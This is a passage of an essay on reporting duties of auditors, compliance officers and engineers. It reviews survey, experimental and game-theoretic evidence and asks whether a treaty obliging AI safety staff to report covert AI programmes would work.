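# Reporting duties of auditors, compliance officers and engineers, and whether a treaty should give them to AI safety staff

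## What a duty to report is and who has one

Most employees who discover wrongdoing at work can choose whether to report it. Others must report it because their job, their profession or a statute requires it. Auditors, engineers and compliance officers (who check that a firm obeys the rules of its trade) are the best-known examples. Governments and professional bodies rely on such duties because people inside an organisation can see things that an outside inspector cannot. Since the 1980s, researchers in management and accounting have studied who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them.

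A state or company that had agreed to limit AI development could run a secret programme that broke the agreement, and the first people to notice might be its own AI safety staff, who test models, assess their risks and manage safeguards. A treaty could oblige them to report what they found. It is hard to judge whether they would do so without knowing how a duty to report affects behaviour in the occupations that already have one.

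### Two employees and a false invoice

At a hypothetical furniture company, the sales manager has invented an order to improve the quarter's figures. The files hold an invoice for four hundred desks, but none have left the warehouse. A sales clerk who does the filing and an internal auditor both come across the invoice. The auditor's job is to check the company's records and controls and tell its management or board about any problems. Both employees are observers, meaning people who have seen or learned of wrongdoing, whether or not they report it.

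A role-prescribed duty is an obligation to report that comes with a person's job, professional code or legal office. The auditor has one, so she is a role reporter if she reports the invoice. If the clerk reports it, he is a non-role reporter, even if the staff handbook tells everyone to speak up, because an obligation that all employees share does not distinguish him from the others.

In practice, the line between people who have a duty to report and people who don't is less clear. Brown (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, notes that in most Australian police services, and in agencies that deal with child safety, every member may have a legal or contractual obligation to report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Of the public servants in the study who had reported something, 58 per cent said a legal responsibility to report was a very or extremely important reason for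 doing so. The researchers estimated that only 29 per cent had reported as part of their job, so many felt bound to report even though their role did not require it.

The reporting rate is the share of observers who report, and it depends heavily on who is counted. Of the 7,663 public servants in Brown's survey, 28 per cent had formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they knew of. Among those who had direct evidence of any wrongdoing, the figure was 39 per cent. An auditor sees more false invoices than a clerk does, so she will file more reports even if she is no more willing to report any particular one.

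An internal channel is a person or office inside the organisation that can receive a report and act on it. For the clerk, this might be a supervisor, a hotline or the auditor. In Australia, an eligible whistleblower can make a protected disclosure to a member of the company's audit team, who must then follow the rules protecting his identity, according to the companies regulator, ASIC. An external channel is a recipient outside the organisation, such as a regulator, a police force or a treaty body (an international organisation that receives declarations and reports under an agreement).

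Reprisal is harm that someone suffers for reporting, from exclusion and poor appraisals to dismissal or prosecution. A duty to report does not guarantee protection from it. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli cited a US Defense Department auditor who had reported price-gouging by a supplier of aircraft parts. He alleged that the department then transferred him against his will.

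### Where the duty comes from

The weakest source of a duty to report is the job description. The furniture company hired the auditor to find and report errors, so if she doesn't report the invoice and her manager finds out, she can expect a bad appraisal and may lose her job. But the company can rewrite the job description, and the managers who would punish her for staying silent may be the same ones who would prefer that she did. Near and Miceli noted that people in oversight jobs can face unofficial pressure to stay quiet about things they are officially required to report.

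An auditor who belongs to an accountancy body must follow its professional code whichever company employs her, and her manager cannot waive it. *Why whistleblowing is a requirement* (2025), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), presents reporting suspected non-compliance as an obligation. A professional body can reprimand or expel a member who stays silent, and where the law reserves the work for licensed people, a member who loses her licence can no longer practise. Neither the code nor these penalties apply to the clerk, who has no licence.

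Statutes carry the heaviest penalties. South Africa's Auditing Profession Act of 2005 applies to external auditors, the independent accountants who examine a company's accounts. An auditor who fails to report an irregularity that he ought to have reported risks a fine, prison or both, and professional discipline may follow. One person can therefore have a duty to report from more than one source. Whatever the source, nobody can be punished for staying silent without proof that they knew about the problem. An auditor's working papers may help prove this by listing the invoices she examined, but a clerk probably leaves no such record.

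The recipient matters as much as the penalty. If the auditor's duty is to tell her superiors, she meets it by sending a memo to the head of internal audit, even if he ignores it and the false sale stays in the accounts. The South African auditor has to tell a regulator, so the company's managers cannot end the matter by ignoring the report. A duty to report outside the company is more demanding for the person who has it. Reviewing earlier work, Ahmad, Smith and Ismail (2013), in *Internal Whistleblowing Intentions by Internal Auditors*, gave the usual case for preferring internal reports, which is that going outside can breach obligations to the employer and bring damaging publicity.

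People who have no duty to report outside their organisation rarely do. Brown's team studied non-role reporters whose complaints concerned the public interest and not just a personal grievance. About 97 per cent first went to someone inside their agency, and fewer than 10 per cent of the cases involved an outside body at any stage. So most of what researchers know about reporting concerns internal reporting, and internal reporting rates are poor evidence of how many people would write to a regulator, let alone a foreign inspectorate.

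### Whether role reporting is whistleblowing

Researchers disagree about whether the auditor's memo counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli supplied the definition that most later studies use, under which whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. They explicitly included internal auditors and ombudsmen as whistleblowers whose role prescribes the act. They also argued that any report may threaten an organisation, because it shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. A manager with something to hide therefore has much the same reason to retaliate against the auditor as against the clerk.

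Peter Jubb's *Whistleblowing* (1999) uses a narrower definition, treating the act as a public accusation against an organisation that requires disloyalty to it. The person must choose freely to disclose, and must disclose to an external party, but their motive does not matter. *Auditors as Whistleblowers* (Jubb 2000) applies this definition to auditing and concludes that neither internal audit reports nor ordinary statutory audit reports qualify. For Jubb, whistleblowing centres on a conflict of loyalties, which starts from a duty to respect the organisation's rights over its own information. An internal auditor who reports the company's information to the company does not betray its confidence. Jubb also worried that the label could hurt auditors because many people dislike informers.

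Jubb is right that a person who does her job differs from one who steps outside it. But his definition excludes not only the auditor but also the clerk, if he takes the invoice only to the auditor, because he never went outside the company.

In practice, a duty to report does not settle whether someone reports, although the appeal to free choice also assumes that it does. Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991), in *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who had observed what they took to be wrongdoing. Although all of them ran audit departments, some did not feel compelled to report, morally or by their role, and those directors were less likely to do so. Ahmad and colleagues, who count auditors as whistleblowers, wrote that an auditor owes obedience to her employer and adherence to her profession's ethics, and has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

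Brown's study separated role reports from other reports because whistleblowing laws and policies mostly aim at reports that would be less likely without official encouragement. It still considered role reports, because an agency that punishes people for doing their job probably handles every other report badly too.

The choice of definition greatly changes the numbers. Brown's survey found 2,146 people who had reported wrongdoing, or 28 per cent of all respondents. The researchers classed 619 of them as role reporters, based on how they had learned of the matter and whom they had reported. Excluding them and a few people with incomplete answers leaves 1,497, just under 20 per cent of respondents. Leaving out workplace grievances such as bullying brings the share to 12 per cent. Jubb's requirement that the report go to an external recipient would cut it to around 1 per cent, if the survey's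 figure for outside reports holds.

Findings about reprisal also depend on who is counted. In Brown's data, the strongest predictor of mistreatment by management was that the case had gone outside the agency, although the mistreatment may sometimes have come first and driven the person to report outside. A researcher who studies only external reporters is therefore likely to find more reprisal than one who studies all reporters, even before duty is considered. Jubb's definition can't be used to test whether a duty changes behaviour, because it excludes the auditors from the comparison. Using the neutral word "reporting", and noting whose job required it, avoids the problem.

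### Why role reporters might report more

Suppose a survey finds that seven in ten auditors report the false invoices they see and only three in ten clerks do. The auditors' duty to report could explain the gap, but so could at least three other things about auditors, and a treaty that gave AI safety staff only the duty would not give them the others.

The case for a duty to report is easy to make. The duty penalises silence, and it makes clear who is responsible for reporting, when doubt about this stops many people from acting. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose work on bystanders was the starting point for Ahmad and colleagues, argued that witnesses to an emergency must decide that helping is their own responsibility before they will help, and that the presence of other witnesses makes this less likely. A clerk who sees a problem can assume that someone in accounts has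 noticed it, but an auditor knows that reporting it is his job. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, a 2009 research review by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, found fairly consistent evidence that observers who see reporting as part of their role are more likely to report. But that finding is about how people see their role, often as they describe it in a questionnaire afterwards, and a person who has already reported may well remember it as a duty.

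Better access to evidence might account for the gap instead. The clerk has an odd invoice, but the auditor can ask for the delivery note, ring the warehouse and establish that the desks never moved. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers with convincing evidence were more likely to report. Auditors also receive evidence that other people have gathered. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* surveyed 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturers and found that 71 per cent had received complaints from whistleblowers within two years, and that 65 per cent of the complaints proved true on investigation.

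People who go into auditing may also have been more scrupulous than the average clerk to begin with, and companies may promote such people. Vadera and colleagues found that those who report tend to have more education and higher positions than those who stay silent, though several studies found no such link. In Brown's survey, 71 per cent of role reporters were managers, compared with 18 per cent of the observers who reported nothing. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers defined role reporters, but it does show that a study comparing people by duty can easily end up comparing them by rank.

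The remaining possible explanation is that auditors have easier channels for reporting. The auditor knows whom to write to, and that person expects to hear from her. The clerk may not know that the company has a hotline, or may have to bypass the manager who invented the order. Near and Miceli listed knowing where to complain among the conditions for reporting. When Brown's team asked people why they had reported, knowledge of the process and confidence in it came second only to confidence that someone would act on the report. Of the rival explanations, this one matters most for a covert programme. If auditors report more because someone is expecting the report, a duty to report may achieve very little when it is placed on people who have nobody to tell.

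### What a study has to do

To separate these explanations, researchers must first find the people who stayed silent and sort them, too, by whether they had a duty to report. A list of role reporters and non-role reporters includes only people who spoke, so researchers can't calculate a reporting rate from it.

The cleanest way to test whether a duty to report affects reporting is an experiment. The researcher shows every participant the same invoice and delivery records, offers them all the same channel for reporting, and tells a randomly chosen half that reporting is part of their job. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, and the shared records give them the same evidence. A better version also varies the channel, so that some participants have both a duty and a channel, some have only one, and some have neither. Only that version can show whether a duty has an effect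 without a channel. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants who say what they would do are not risking a job. According to Brown's review of earlier research, fear of reprisal lowers people's stated intention to report but does not necessarily stop those who see no other option.

Researchers can study reporting with real stakes by looking at actual reforms. If a legislature imposes a duty on auditors in one year and leaves a similar occupation alone, a researcher can compare how reporting changed in the two groups. But this comparison may not isolate the duty's effect, because a new duty tends to come with training and a reporting office, and over time it may put some people off the profession. The duty may also change what people notice. An auditor who must report whatever she finds might search harder or might avoid opening certain files, and either would change the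 number of people who notice something reportable as well as the number of reports.

Surveys are cheaper and can reach thousands of workplaces, but they can adjust only for what the questionnaire asked. Miceli and colleagues compared auditors who feel bound to report with auditors who don't, which keeps occupation constant. But the difference may arise because conscientious auditors both feel the duty more and report more. Surveys of current staff, such as Brown's, also miss anyone who resigned or lost their job after reporting. If clerks who report leave more often than auditors who report, these surveys will understate how badly the clerks were treated.

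## Internal auditors in the United States

Companies pay internal auditors to find and report problems. Miceli and colleagues surveyed 653 audit directors, some of whom had stayed silent about wrongdoing they had seen, so a duty to report is not always enough to make people speak. The study is useful mainly for showing how these directors differed from those who reported.

### Felt duty among audit directors

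The researchers relied on the directors' own accounts of what they had done about apparent wrongdoing by employees and managers. They then looked at how each director saw the incident, the job and the employer. Directors were less likely to report wrongdoing if they had a weak sense of duty, rated their own job performance as below average, or worked for a highly bureaucratic organisation.

Directors with much the same formal job can disagree about what it covers. One who accepts that false invoices are her responsibility might think that a safety violation is the legal department's, or that she need not report something the chief executive already knows.

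Some auditors may never have learned what their profession expects. In *Ethics and Pressure* (2016), Rittenberg analysed a worldwide survey from 2015 with 14,518 respondents and found that many internal auditors had received little or no training in the code of ethics of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. Among organisations with their own code of ethics, 77 per cent also supported the IIA's code, compared with 40 per cent of those without one. Auditors are unlikely to be influenced by a duty they have never heard of, although the survey covered a later and much wider group than the directors of 1991.

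Hindsight may have influenced what the directors said about their duty, and perhaps how they rated their own performance. The result is also difficult to apply to AI safety staff, because a treaty that wrote a reporting role into a tester's contract could not give her the moral conviction that she ought to report.

### When directors went outside

Some directors had reported wrongdoing to an external agency instead of someone in the organisation. Miceli and colleagues found this more likely when the director felt that the wrongdoing harmed the public or co-workers, when it involved theft by relatively low-level workers, when few others had observed it, and when the organisation was highly regulated.

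Theft by junior staff is probably on this list because the company is the victim, so a director who calls the police about a warehouseman stealing desks has management's approval. A director who tells a regulator that the chief executive has reported fictitious sales is informing on the people who employ him. The study counts both as external reports, but only the second resembles what a treaty body would want.

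The effect of having few other observers fits Latané and Darley's argument about bystanders. Regulation probably helps because it gives the auditor someone obvious to report to, and sometimes requires disclosure by law. A covert AI programme might well threaten the public, and few people might know about it. The findings suggest that both conditions would make an outside report more likely. But the organisation's leaders would be running the programme, and no regulator would be visiting it.

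### Orders to change a finding

An auditor rarely decides alone what the board will read. At the furniture company, she might draft a finding that four hundred desks never left the warehouse, and her director might ask her to call it a timing difference. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, studied this kind of pressure for the IIA's research foundation. They interviewed heads of audit, ran focus groups and surveyed about 500 North American chief audit executives, the most senior internal auditors in their organisations.

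*Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) summarised the results. Nearly 55 per cent of the executives said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49 per cent said they had been told to avoid high-risk areas. Nearly 32 per cent said they had been ordered to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. Managers therefore sometimes use auditors to retaliate against other people, as well as retaliating against the auditors themselves.

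The 55 per cent figure may be somewhat high. In the worldwide survey of 2015, which included a very similar question, only 29 per cent of chief audit executives reported such pressure. Among North American auditors of all ranks, the figure was 25 per cent, with another 6 per cent preferring not to answer. Rittenberg thought the two surveys supported each other, but the gap is wide. Miller, in her slides on the project, called the North American questionnaire a "flash survey", and auditors who had experienced such pressure may have been keener to answer it. Both surveys counted any auditor who had received even one such order in a whole career, so neither figure measures the share of findings that somebody changed.

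Most of the pressure seems to concern embarrassment rather than crime. When Rittenberg looked at the reasons for it, at least 70 per cent of auditors in both large and small departments said the finding would have reflected badly on operational managers. Far fewer mentioned executives misusing company money. He also accepted that some of the pressure comes from honest disagreement about the facts.

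The source of the pressure depends on the auditor's rank. Among chief audit executives who had felt it, and who could name several sources, 38 per cent named the chief executive, 25 per cent operations managers and 24 per cent the chief financial officer. Another 18 per cent named the board or its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and are supposed to protect the auditors. Among staff auditors, 44 per cent named the internal audit department itself. Rittenberg suggested innocent explanations, such as inexperienced staff raising trivial points or writing them up badly, but his data could not confirm them. A head of internal audit under pressure from the chief executive may also pass it down. Either way, a junior auditor who raises a concern internally must often take it to the person who wants her finding changed.

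### Reprisals against auditors

Outright retaliation seems fairly uncommon, at least by auditors' own accounts. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a short news item, covers a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. Most of the cases involved waste, embezzlement, or bribes and kickbacks. About 8 per cent of the auditors had experienced retaliation, according to Miceli, who co-wrote the study. In a 2011 survey of American workers generally, which the CFA Institute cited in *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. The difference fits the idea that having a reporting role protects people, but two surveys with different samples cannot establish it.

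Auditors may also suffer consequences that they do not call retaliation. In the 2015 worldwide survey, respondents were asked whether they or members of their team had experienced particular consequences for standing their ground on an audit issue. Rittenberg reported that 33 per cent selected exclusion from meetings, 18 per cent loss of opportunities, 4 per cent budget cuts, and 1 per cent each demotion and a pay cut. Another 13 per cent described something else, including frozen pay, refused requests for staff, and the outsourcing of the whole audit department. Because respondents could answer for their team, the share of individuals affected is presumably lower.

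Several of the measures companies have taken against internal auditors would make little sense against a clerk. An auditor who is excluded from executive meetings, which a clerk never attends, stops hearing about new projects and so cannot audit them. Miller described a chief audit executive who took an issue to the board over an executive's objections and was afterwards excluded from key executive meetings. Other companies restricted auditors' access to information, denied them resources or eliminated their jobs through restructuring. One executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could present the results, which swayed the conclusion. In another case, the chief executive refused to meet the head of audit, on a lawyer's advice, to avoid having direct knowledge of the problem.

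Narrowing an auditor's scope or rewriting her report can punish her and also make her next finding less likely to reach anyone. A company can easily deny that such measures are retaliation, because companies cut audit departments for many reasons. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* (2026) reported that the share of North American audit departments with budget cuts rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2025. Of the 373 auditors in the same survey, 18 per cent said that their staff had shrunk, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. Most of these cuts were probably routine cost-saving, so an audit chief who lost two posts after an awkward report would struggle to prove that the company was punishing her.

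An internal auditor's protection against removal depends on who controls her job. According to Rittenberg's figures, 80 per cent of North American audit departments report to the board or audit committee on matters such as the audit plan. But 36 per cent report to the chief financial officer for daily administration, even though they check his accounts, and management formally evaluates 61 per cent of chief audit executives. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* surveyed American manufacturers and found that chief auditors were more likely to receive whistleblowers' complaints where the audit committee took part in decisions to dismiss the chief auditor. This is only a correlation, but employees may be more willing to confide in an auditor whom management cannot easily dismiss.

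Anonymity is a poor substitute for that protection. The survey of 490 auditors suggested that people who complain anonymously may face more retaliation, if their identity later comes out, than people who complain openly. An auditor's ordinary findings also go out under her department's name. Many auditors still want anonymity. In a 2024 survey by the IIA's South African branch, 56 per cent of respondents would report unethical behaviour only if they could remain anonymous, and 11 per cent had experienced retaliation or intimidation for doing their job objectively, down from 24 per cent in 2021 (branch statement in ITWeb, *Protect internal auditors now*, 2025).

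### The profession's rules on going outside

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) replaced the profession's old code of ethics. The new standards, which use "must" for unconditional requirements, say that internal auditors must not conceal or omit findings. An auditor who identifies a legal violation must report it to a person or body with authority to act, "as specified in laws, regulations, and applicable policies and procedures". The old code required auditors only to make the disclosures that the law and the profession expected. *Standards Update Mapping old to new*, which compares the two texts, notes that the requirement to report illegal behaviour is now explicit.

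The auditor has a duty to report outside the organisation only if a law or the employer's own policy requires it. If the furniture company's policy names the general counsel, the auditor can comply by telling the general counsel. The chief audit executive should report unethical behaviour by a senior manager to the board, and unethical behaviour by the board's chair to the whole board. The standards name no specific recipient above the board. If the entire board had approved the false sales, the auditor would need a law that specified where to report them, as external auditors have in some countries.

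Reporting outside the organisation without such a law could breach the Institute of Internal Auditors' rules. The Institute's examples of discreditable behaviour include disclosing confidential information without proper authorisation and overlooking illegal activities that the organisation condones. An auditor whose board condones a crime may find it hard to avoid both.

Earlier guidance left auditors to decide whether to report a concern outside the organization. *Internal audit and whistleblowing*, a paper by the Chartered IIA, the British professional body, treats a report to senior management or the board as normal audit work. If they ignore or override the concern, the auditor may have to consider telling a regulator or the public. The paper quotes the profession's advice that this is ultimately the auditor's own professional decision. She needs substantial, credible evidence and a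 legal, professional or ethical obligation to go further.

Some in the profession want more legal backing, presumably because they do not think professional standards are enough. IFACI's *Appendix How to implement the GIAS in the european public sector* (2025), a guide to applying the standards in European public bodies, recommends advocating for laws that require public-sector internal auditors to report key issues. It also suggests that governments protect them from retaliation.

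### Whether senior auditors overstate their reporting

Nearly all of this evidence is auditors' accounts of their own experience, and much of it comes from heads of department. The Internal Audit Foundation's *North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) accepted answers only from the highest-ranking auditor in each organisation. The directors of 1991 had more reason than most employees to exaggerate how much they reported, because an audit director who admits that she let wrongdoing pass is admitting that she failed at her job.

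In Rittenberg's figures, only 5 per cent of chief audit executives declined to say whether anyone had directed them to suppress or change a finding, compared with 14 per cent of staff auditors. Senior auditors therefore do not seem especially reluctant to answer awkward questions. This is only a partial check, because the question covered whether somebody had given the order, and a senior auditor would most want to hide that she had obeyed it. A director who softened a finding could also truthfully tell a researcher that she had reported the matter. A survey of directors would then count the false invoice as reported, even though the auditor who found it might say that her director had buried it.

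This objection is more damaging to estimates of how often auditors report than to the link between felt duty and reporting. If all the directors exaggerated equally, those who felt bound to report would still show higher rates of reporting. The link would be misleading if the directors with the strongest sense of duty also exaggerated the most, which is quite possible, because they would be the most ashamed of having stayed silent. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by comparing auditors' working papers with the reports that went to the board to see which findings were dropped.

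## Experiments and reforms that impose a duty

The audit directors who felt bound to report may have been more conscientious than the others, so a better test is to give the duty to some people and not to others. Researchers have mostly done this with hypothetical cases, describing an offence to employees or students and varying what the law or the job requires of them.

### Duties compared with rewards and protection

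Legislators can encourage reporting by protecting employees who report, obliging employees to report, fining those who stay silent, or paying those who report. The law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared these four methods in *The Incentives Matrix* (Texas Law Review, 2010). They asked a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to illegal conduct at work.

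The survey had eight versions. One described only a duty to report, and another added a fine for breaking the duty. The other six offered protection, a low reward or a high reward, each with and without a duty. Comparing them can show what a duty adds to protection or to a reward, and what a fine adds to a duty. But every version included some legal incentive, so the study can't show how many more people would report under a duty than under no law at all.

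The best way to encourage reporting depended on how wrong the offence seemed. Where people generally found the violation morally offensive, Feldman and Lobel concluded that a duty might be enough and that a reward could even reduce reporting. Where people felt no moral need to report, a low reward worked worst, producing less reporting than protection alone or a duty alone. Most participants did not see reporting as good citizenship when such a reward was offered.

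Suppose the furniture company were hiding that its varnish was poisonous. These results suggest that a law requiring the clerk to report it might work well, because he would already think that silence was wrong. If the company had merely recorded a sale a week early, he might see this as a technicality, and a small reward would probably be less effective than a duty with no reward.

The usual explanation for why small rewards work poorly is "crowding out", in which a payment weakens a person's moral reasons for acting. A blood donor who receives a fee, for example, may start to see the donation as a poorly paid sale. A duty involves no payment, so it should be less likely to have this effect. But the theory is contested. Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, pointed out that most of the original psychological studies concerned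 people's interest in a task, which may be easier or harder to crowd out than a moral conviction.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a later laboratory experiment in which people decided whether to report misconduct that benefits a firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out people's other motives. If rewards work that well outside the laboratory, a duty may have an advantage over them only when the payments are very small.

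A duty to report may also change what people think others expect of them. An employee who privately favours reporting may keep quiet because he thinks his colleagues would despise him for it, and a law that requires him to report is a sign that society approves. Feldman and Lobel expected a duty to have this effect in addition to the effect of any financial penalty. Two studies make this plausible. In a study of Israeli soldiers described by Vadera and colleagues, the soldiers' intention to report depended much more on what they thought others expected than on their own attitude to reporting. In a survey of 296 South Korean police officers, these perceived expectations were the only one of three factors tested that predicted willingness to report externally. However, the law is only one source of such expectations, and an employee's friends at work may want him to keep quiet.

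The average effect of a duty will also depend partly on who holds the job. In Feldman and Lobel's surveys, women gave more weight than men to a legal duty and to protection from retaliation, while men cared more about the size of the reward.

The eight versions changed the incentive to report but not who would receive the report, so the study does not test whether a duty still works when an employee has nobody to tell.

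### Making reporting part of the job

A law that covers every employee does not make any of them a role reporter. *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (1992), by Treviño and Victor, came closer to testing a reporting role. Vadera and colleagues summarise its two studies, which used written scenarios, one about cheating by students and the other about theft by workers in a fast-food restaurant. Each study had four versions, which varied whether the misconduct threatened the group's interests and whether reporting was a responsibility of the group's members.

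Treviño and Victor predicted that a responsibility to report would make people more inclined to report a peer and would affect how the group judged anyone who reported one. The results gave these predictions mixed support.

How the group judges a reporter matters because disapproval can hurt the person who reports. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide for managers, observes that colleagues sometimes see people who speak up as traitors, even when the report stays inside the organisation. Colleagues might be more forgiving of someone who had to report, but the mixed results give little reason to count on it. Treviño and Victor's scenario also made all members of the group responsible for reporting, so nobody stood out as the person whose job it was. An internal auditor does stand out, which may make her role more effective or just make her easier to blame.

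A follow-up by Victor, Treviño and Shapiro (1993) replaced invented cases with 159 questionnaires from workers at 18 fast-food restaurants. Workers were more inclined to report a colleague's theft if they saw reporting as part of their role, if the theft affected the group's interests, and if they thought the procedures were fair. Actual reporting was correlated with that inclination and with workers' views about whether punishment was just. Seeing reporting as part of the job may therefore make people more willing to report, but whether they do also depends on how they expect the organisation to treat the offender. As with the audit directors, hindsight may have shaped the workers' answers.

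A comparison of two occupations gives less support to the idea that a role makes people report. In a 2006 doctoral dissertation that Vadera and colleagues also reviewed, Seifert gave scenarios to 273 internal auditors and 244 management accountants, who prepare financial information for a company's managers. Checking for wrongdoing is much more central to the auditors' job, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a report would be. Taken together, the two groups rated a report most likely when the procedures, the outcome and the treatment of the reporter were all fair, and least likely when all three were unfair.

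Seifert's finding fits the suspicion that auditors report more in practice because they see more evidence and have easier channels. When accountants receive the same facts on paper, the difference in reporting disappears. But this isn't a clean test, because the participants weren't randomly assigned to their occupations. They also all belonged to professional institutes, so the accountants may have felt professional obligations too. The furniture company's clerk, who belongs to no profession, might have answered differently.

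### Why naming one person matters

A simple model can show a weakness in Treviño and Victor's shared responsibility. Suppose ten people in the accounts office have all seen the false invoice. Each wants somebody to report it, and one report is enough, but whoever makes it will suffer for it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Let b be the benefit each observer gets if somebody reports, and let c, which is smaller than b, be the loss to anyone who reports. An observer would report if sure that everyone else would stay silent, but not if sure that somebody else would report. If the observers are all alike and cannot agree on who should act, the model's solution is that each reports with a certain probability, at which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

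That probability follows from comparing the two choices. An observer who reports gets b − c, while one who stays silent gets b unless all the others are silent too. With N observers, each silent with probability q, the chance that all the others stay silent is q^(N−1). Observers will choose at random only if both choices have the same expected payoff, so b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b. Each observer therefore reports with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the probability that nobody reports is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

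If reporting costs half as much as the benefit it brings each person, so that c/b is 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Number of observers | Chance that a given observer reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Adding observers makes silence more likely, because each person becomes less willing to report, which outweighs the larger number who could. When what an observer loses by reporting is half the benefit, the chance of silence rises towards 50 per cent as the group grows. The size of that loss matters even more than the number of observers. If it is nine-tenths of the benefit, nobody reports in 81 per cent of cases with two observers and in 89 per cent with ten.

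If everybody in the accounts office knows that reporting is the auditor's job, she has no reason to expect the clerk to do it for her. She gains b − c by reporting and nothing by staying silent, so she reports, and the chance of silence falls from 46 per cent to zero. In the model the duty works without any penalty, because it removes doubt about who should report.

This result depends on the auditor caring enough about the outcome. If reporting would end her career or put her in prison, c may exceed b, and she would stay silent even if she were the only person who knew. The model also assumes that observers know about one another and that one report is enough. Staff on a secret project may not know who else has noticed the problem, and a regulator may not believe a single employee.

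Naming one person can also backfire if the others come to rely on her. In the example with ten observers, somebody reports in 54 per cent of cases when nobody is assigned to do so. If the company appoints one of them as auditor and the other nine leave the reporting to her, the appointment helps only if she reports in more than 54 per cent of cases. If she gives in to pressure from her director, the company could end up with fewer reports than if it had appointed nobody. A rule that names one person but still encourages everyone else to report would reduce this risk, although it would bring back some of the uncertainty about who will act.

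### Penalties for staying silent

A penalty can make the named person report even when she cares little about the wrongdoing. If the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance that she will incur it) is greater than c, and she would face it whether or not somebody else reported, reporting is her better choice whatever her colleagues do.

Suppose the auditor would lose two years' salary if she reported, because the company would dismiss her, and the penalty for silence is five years' salary. If the penalty is her only reason to report, she will report only if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 40 per cent. If she thinks it is 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed twenty years' salary to make her report.

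The calculation assumes that the authorities can detect a failure to report and will enforce the penalty. They usually learn that an auditor kept quiet only after the wrongdoing has come to light in some other way. The better a company hides its wrongdoing, the less an employee who says nothing has to fear from the penalty. Legislators could compensate with very heavy penalties, but these can lead people to report trivial matters to protect themselves.

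Penalties can also change how people think about an obligation. Feldman describes a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents steadily rose. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had previously thought of lateness as wrong and now regarded the fine as the price of extra care. Their other explanation, which Feldman and Lobel also report, was that parents who had feared some unknown consequence now knew they would only have to pay a small fine.

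Feldman and Lobel worried that a fine for failing to report could have the same effect, by showing people when reporting is not worth it. The comparison is imperfect, because a parent who pays for twenty minutes of extra care gets something useful in return. Critics also argued that the day-care fines were too low, so the result may apply better to small fines than to fines in general.

Feldman's work with another legal scholar, Doron Teichman, suggests how a legislature could avoid the problem. They found that people were more likely to see a payment as a price if they made it in advance, if it was certain, or if it went to the person they had harmed. They tended to see it as a punishment if it went to the government, came after the event, and was uncertain. People were also less willing to do the harmful thing when the payment looked like a punishment.

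A typical penalty for failing to report has all the features of a punishment. The auditor pays the state, long after she saw the invoice, and only if investigators discover that she knew about it. This uncertainty lowers her expected penalty, but it may also help to preserve her sense that silence is wrong. A small, predictable fine that her employer reimbursed would be much easier to treat as a cost of doing business.

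### More reports and more detection

Even if a duty produces more reports, it may not expose more wrongdoing. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested a related measure, protection for whistleblowers, in a laboratory experiment. Their theory predicted that protection would increase reporting and that the reports would help to detect and deter misconduct. Reporting did increase, but the expected improvements in detection and deterrence did not appear. Unfounded claims and less informative reports only partly explained why.

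The experiment studied protection for employees who report, and a duty to report might lead to better reports than protection does. An employee who expects to lose his job, for example, has a reason to file a weak complaint to gain protection. An auditor with a duty to report gains no such advantage from a false alarm, though she may file doubtful reports to be safe. Because both protection and a duty can lead to weak reports, the number of reports is a poor measure of success.

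This makes real reforms difficult to judge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers. Ethical Systems, citing the SEC's annual report for 2014, says the number of tips had grown by more than 20 per cent since 2012. The rise could mean rewards work, but it could also reflect publicity for the rewards, an increase in fraud, or more worthless tips. The figures have no comparison group, such as a similar industry without rewards, and they don't show how many tips proved true.

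A study of a new reporting duty would therefore have to count the reports that investigators confirmed as well as the total. If reports tripled while confirmed cases stayed the same, the duty would mostly have given investigators more work.

### What people say they would do

Most of the scenario studies asked people how they would behave, and researchers have long suspected that the answers are unreliable. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 participants. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting.

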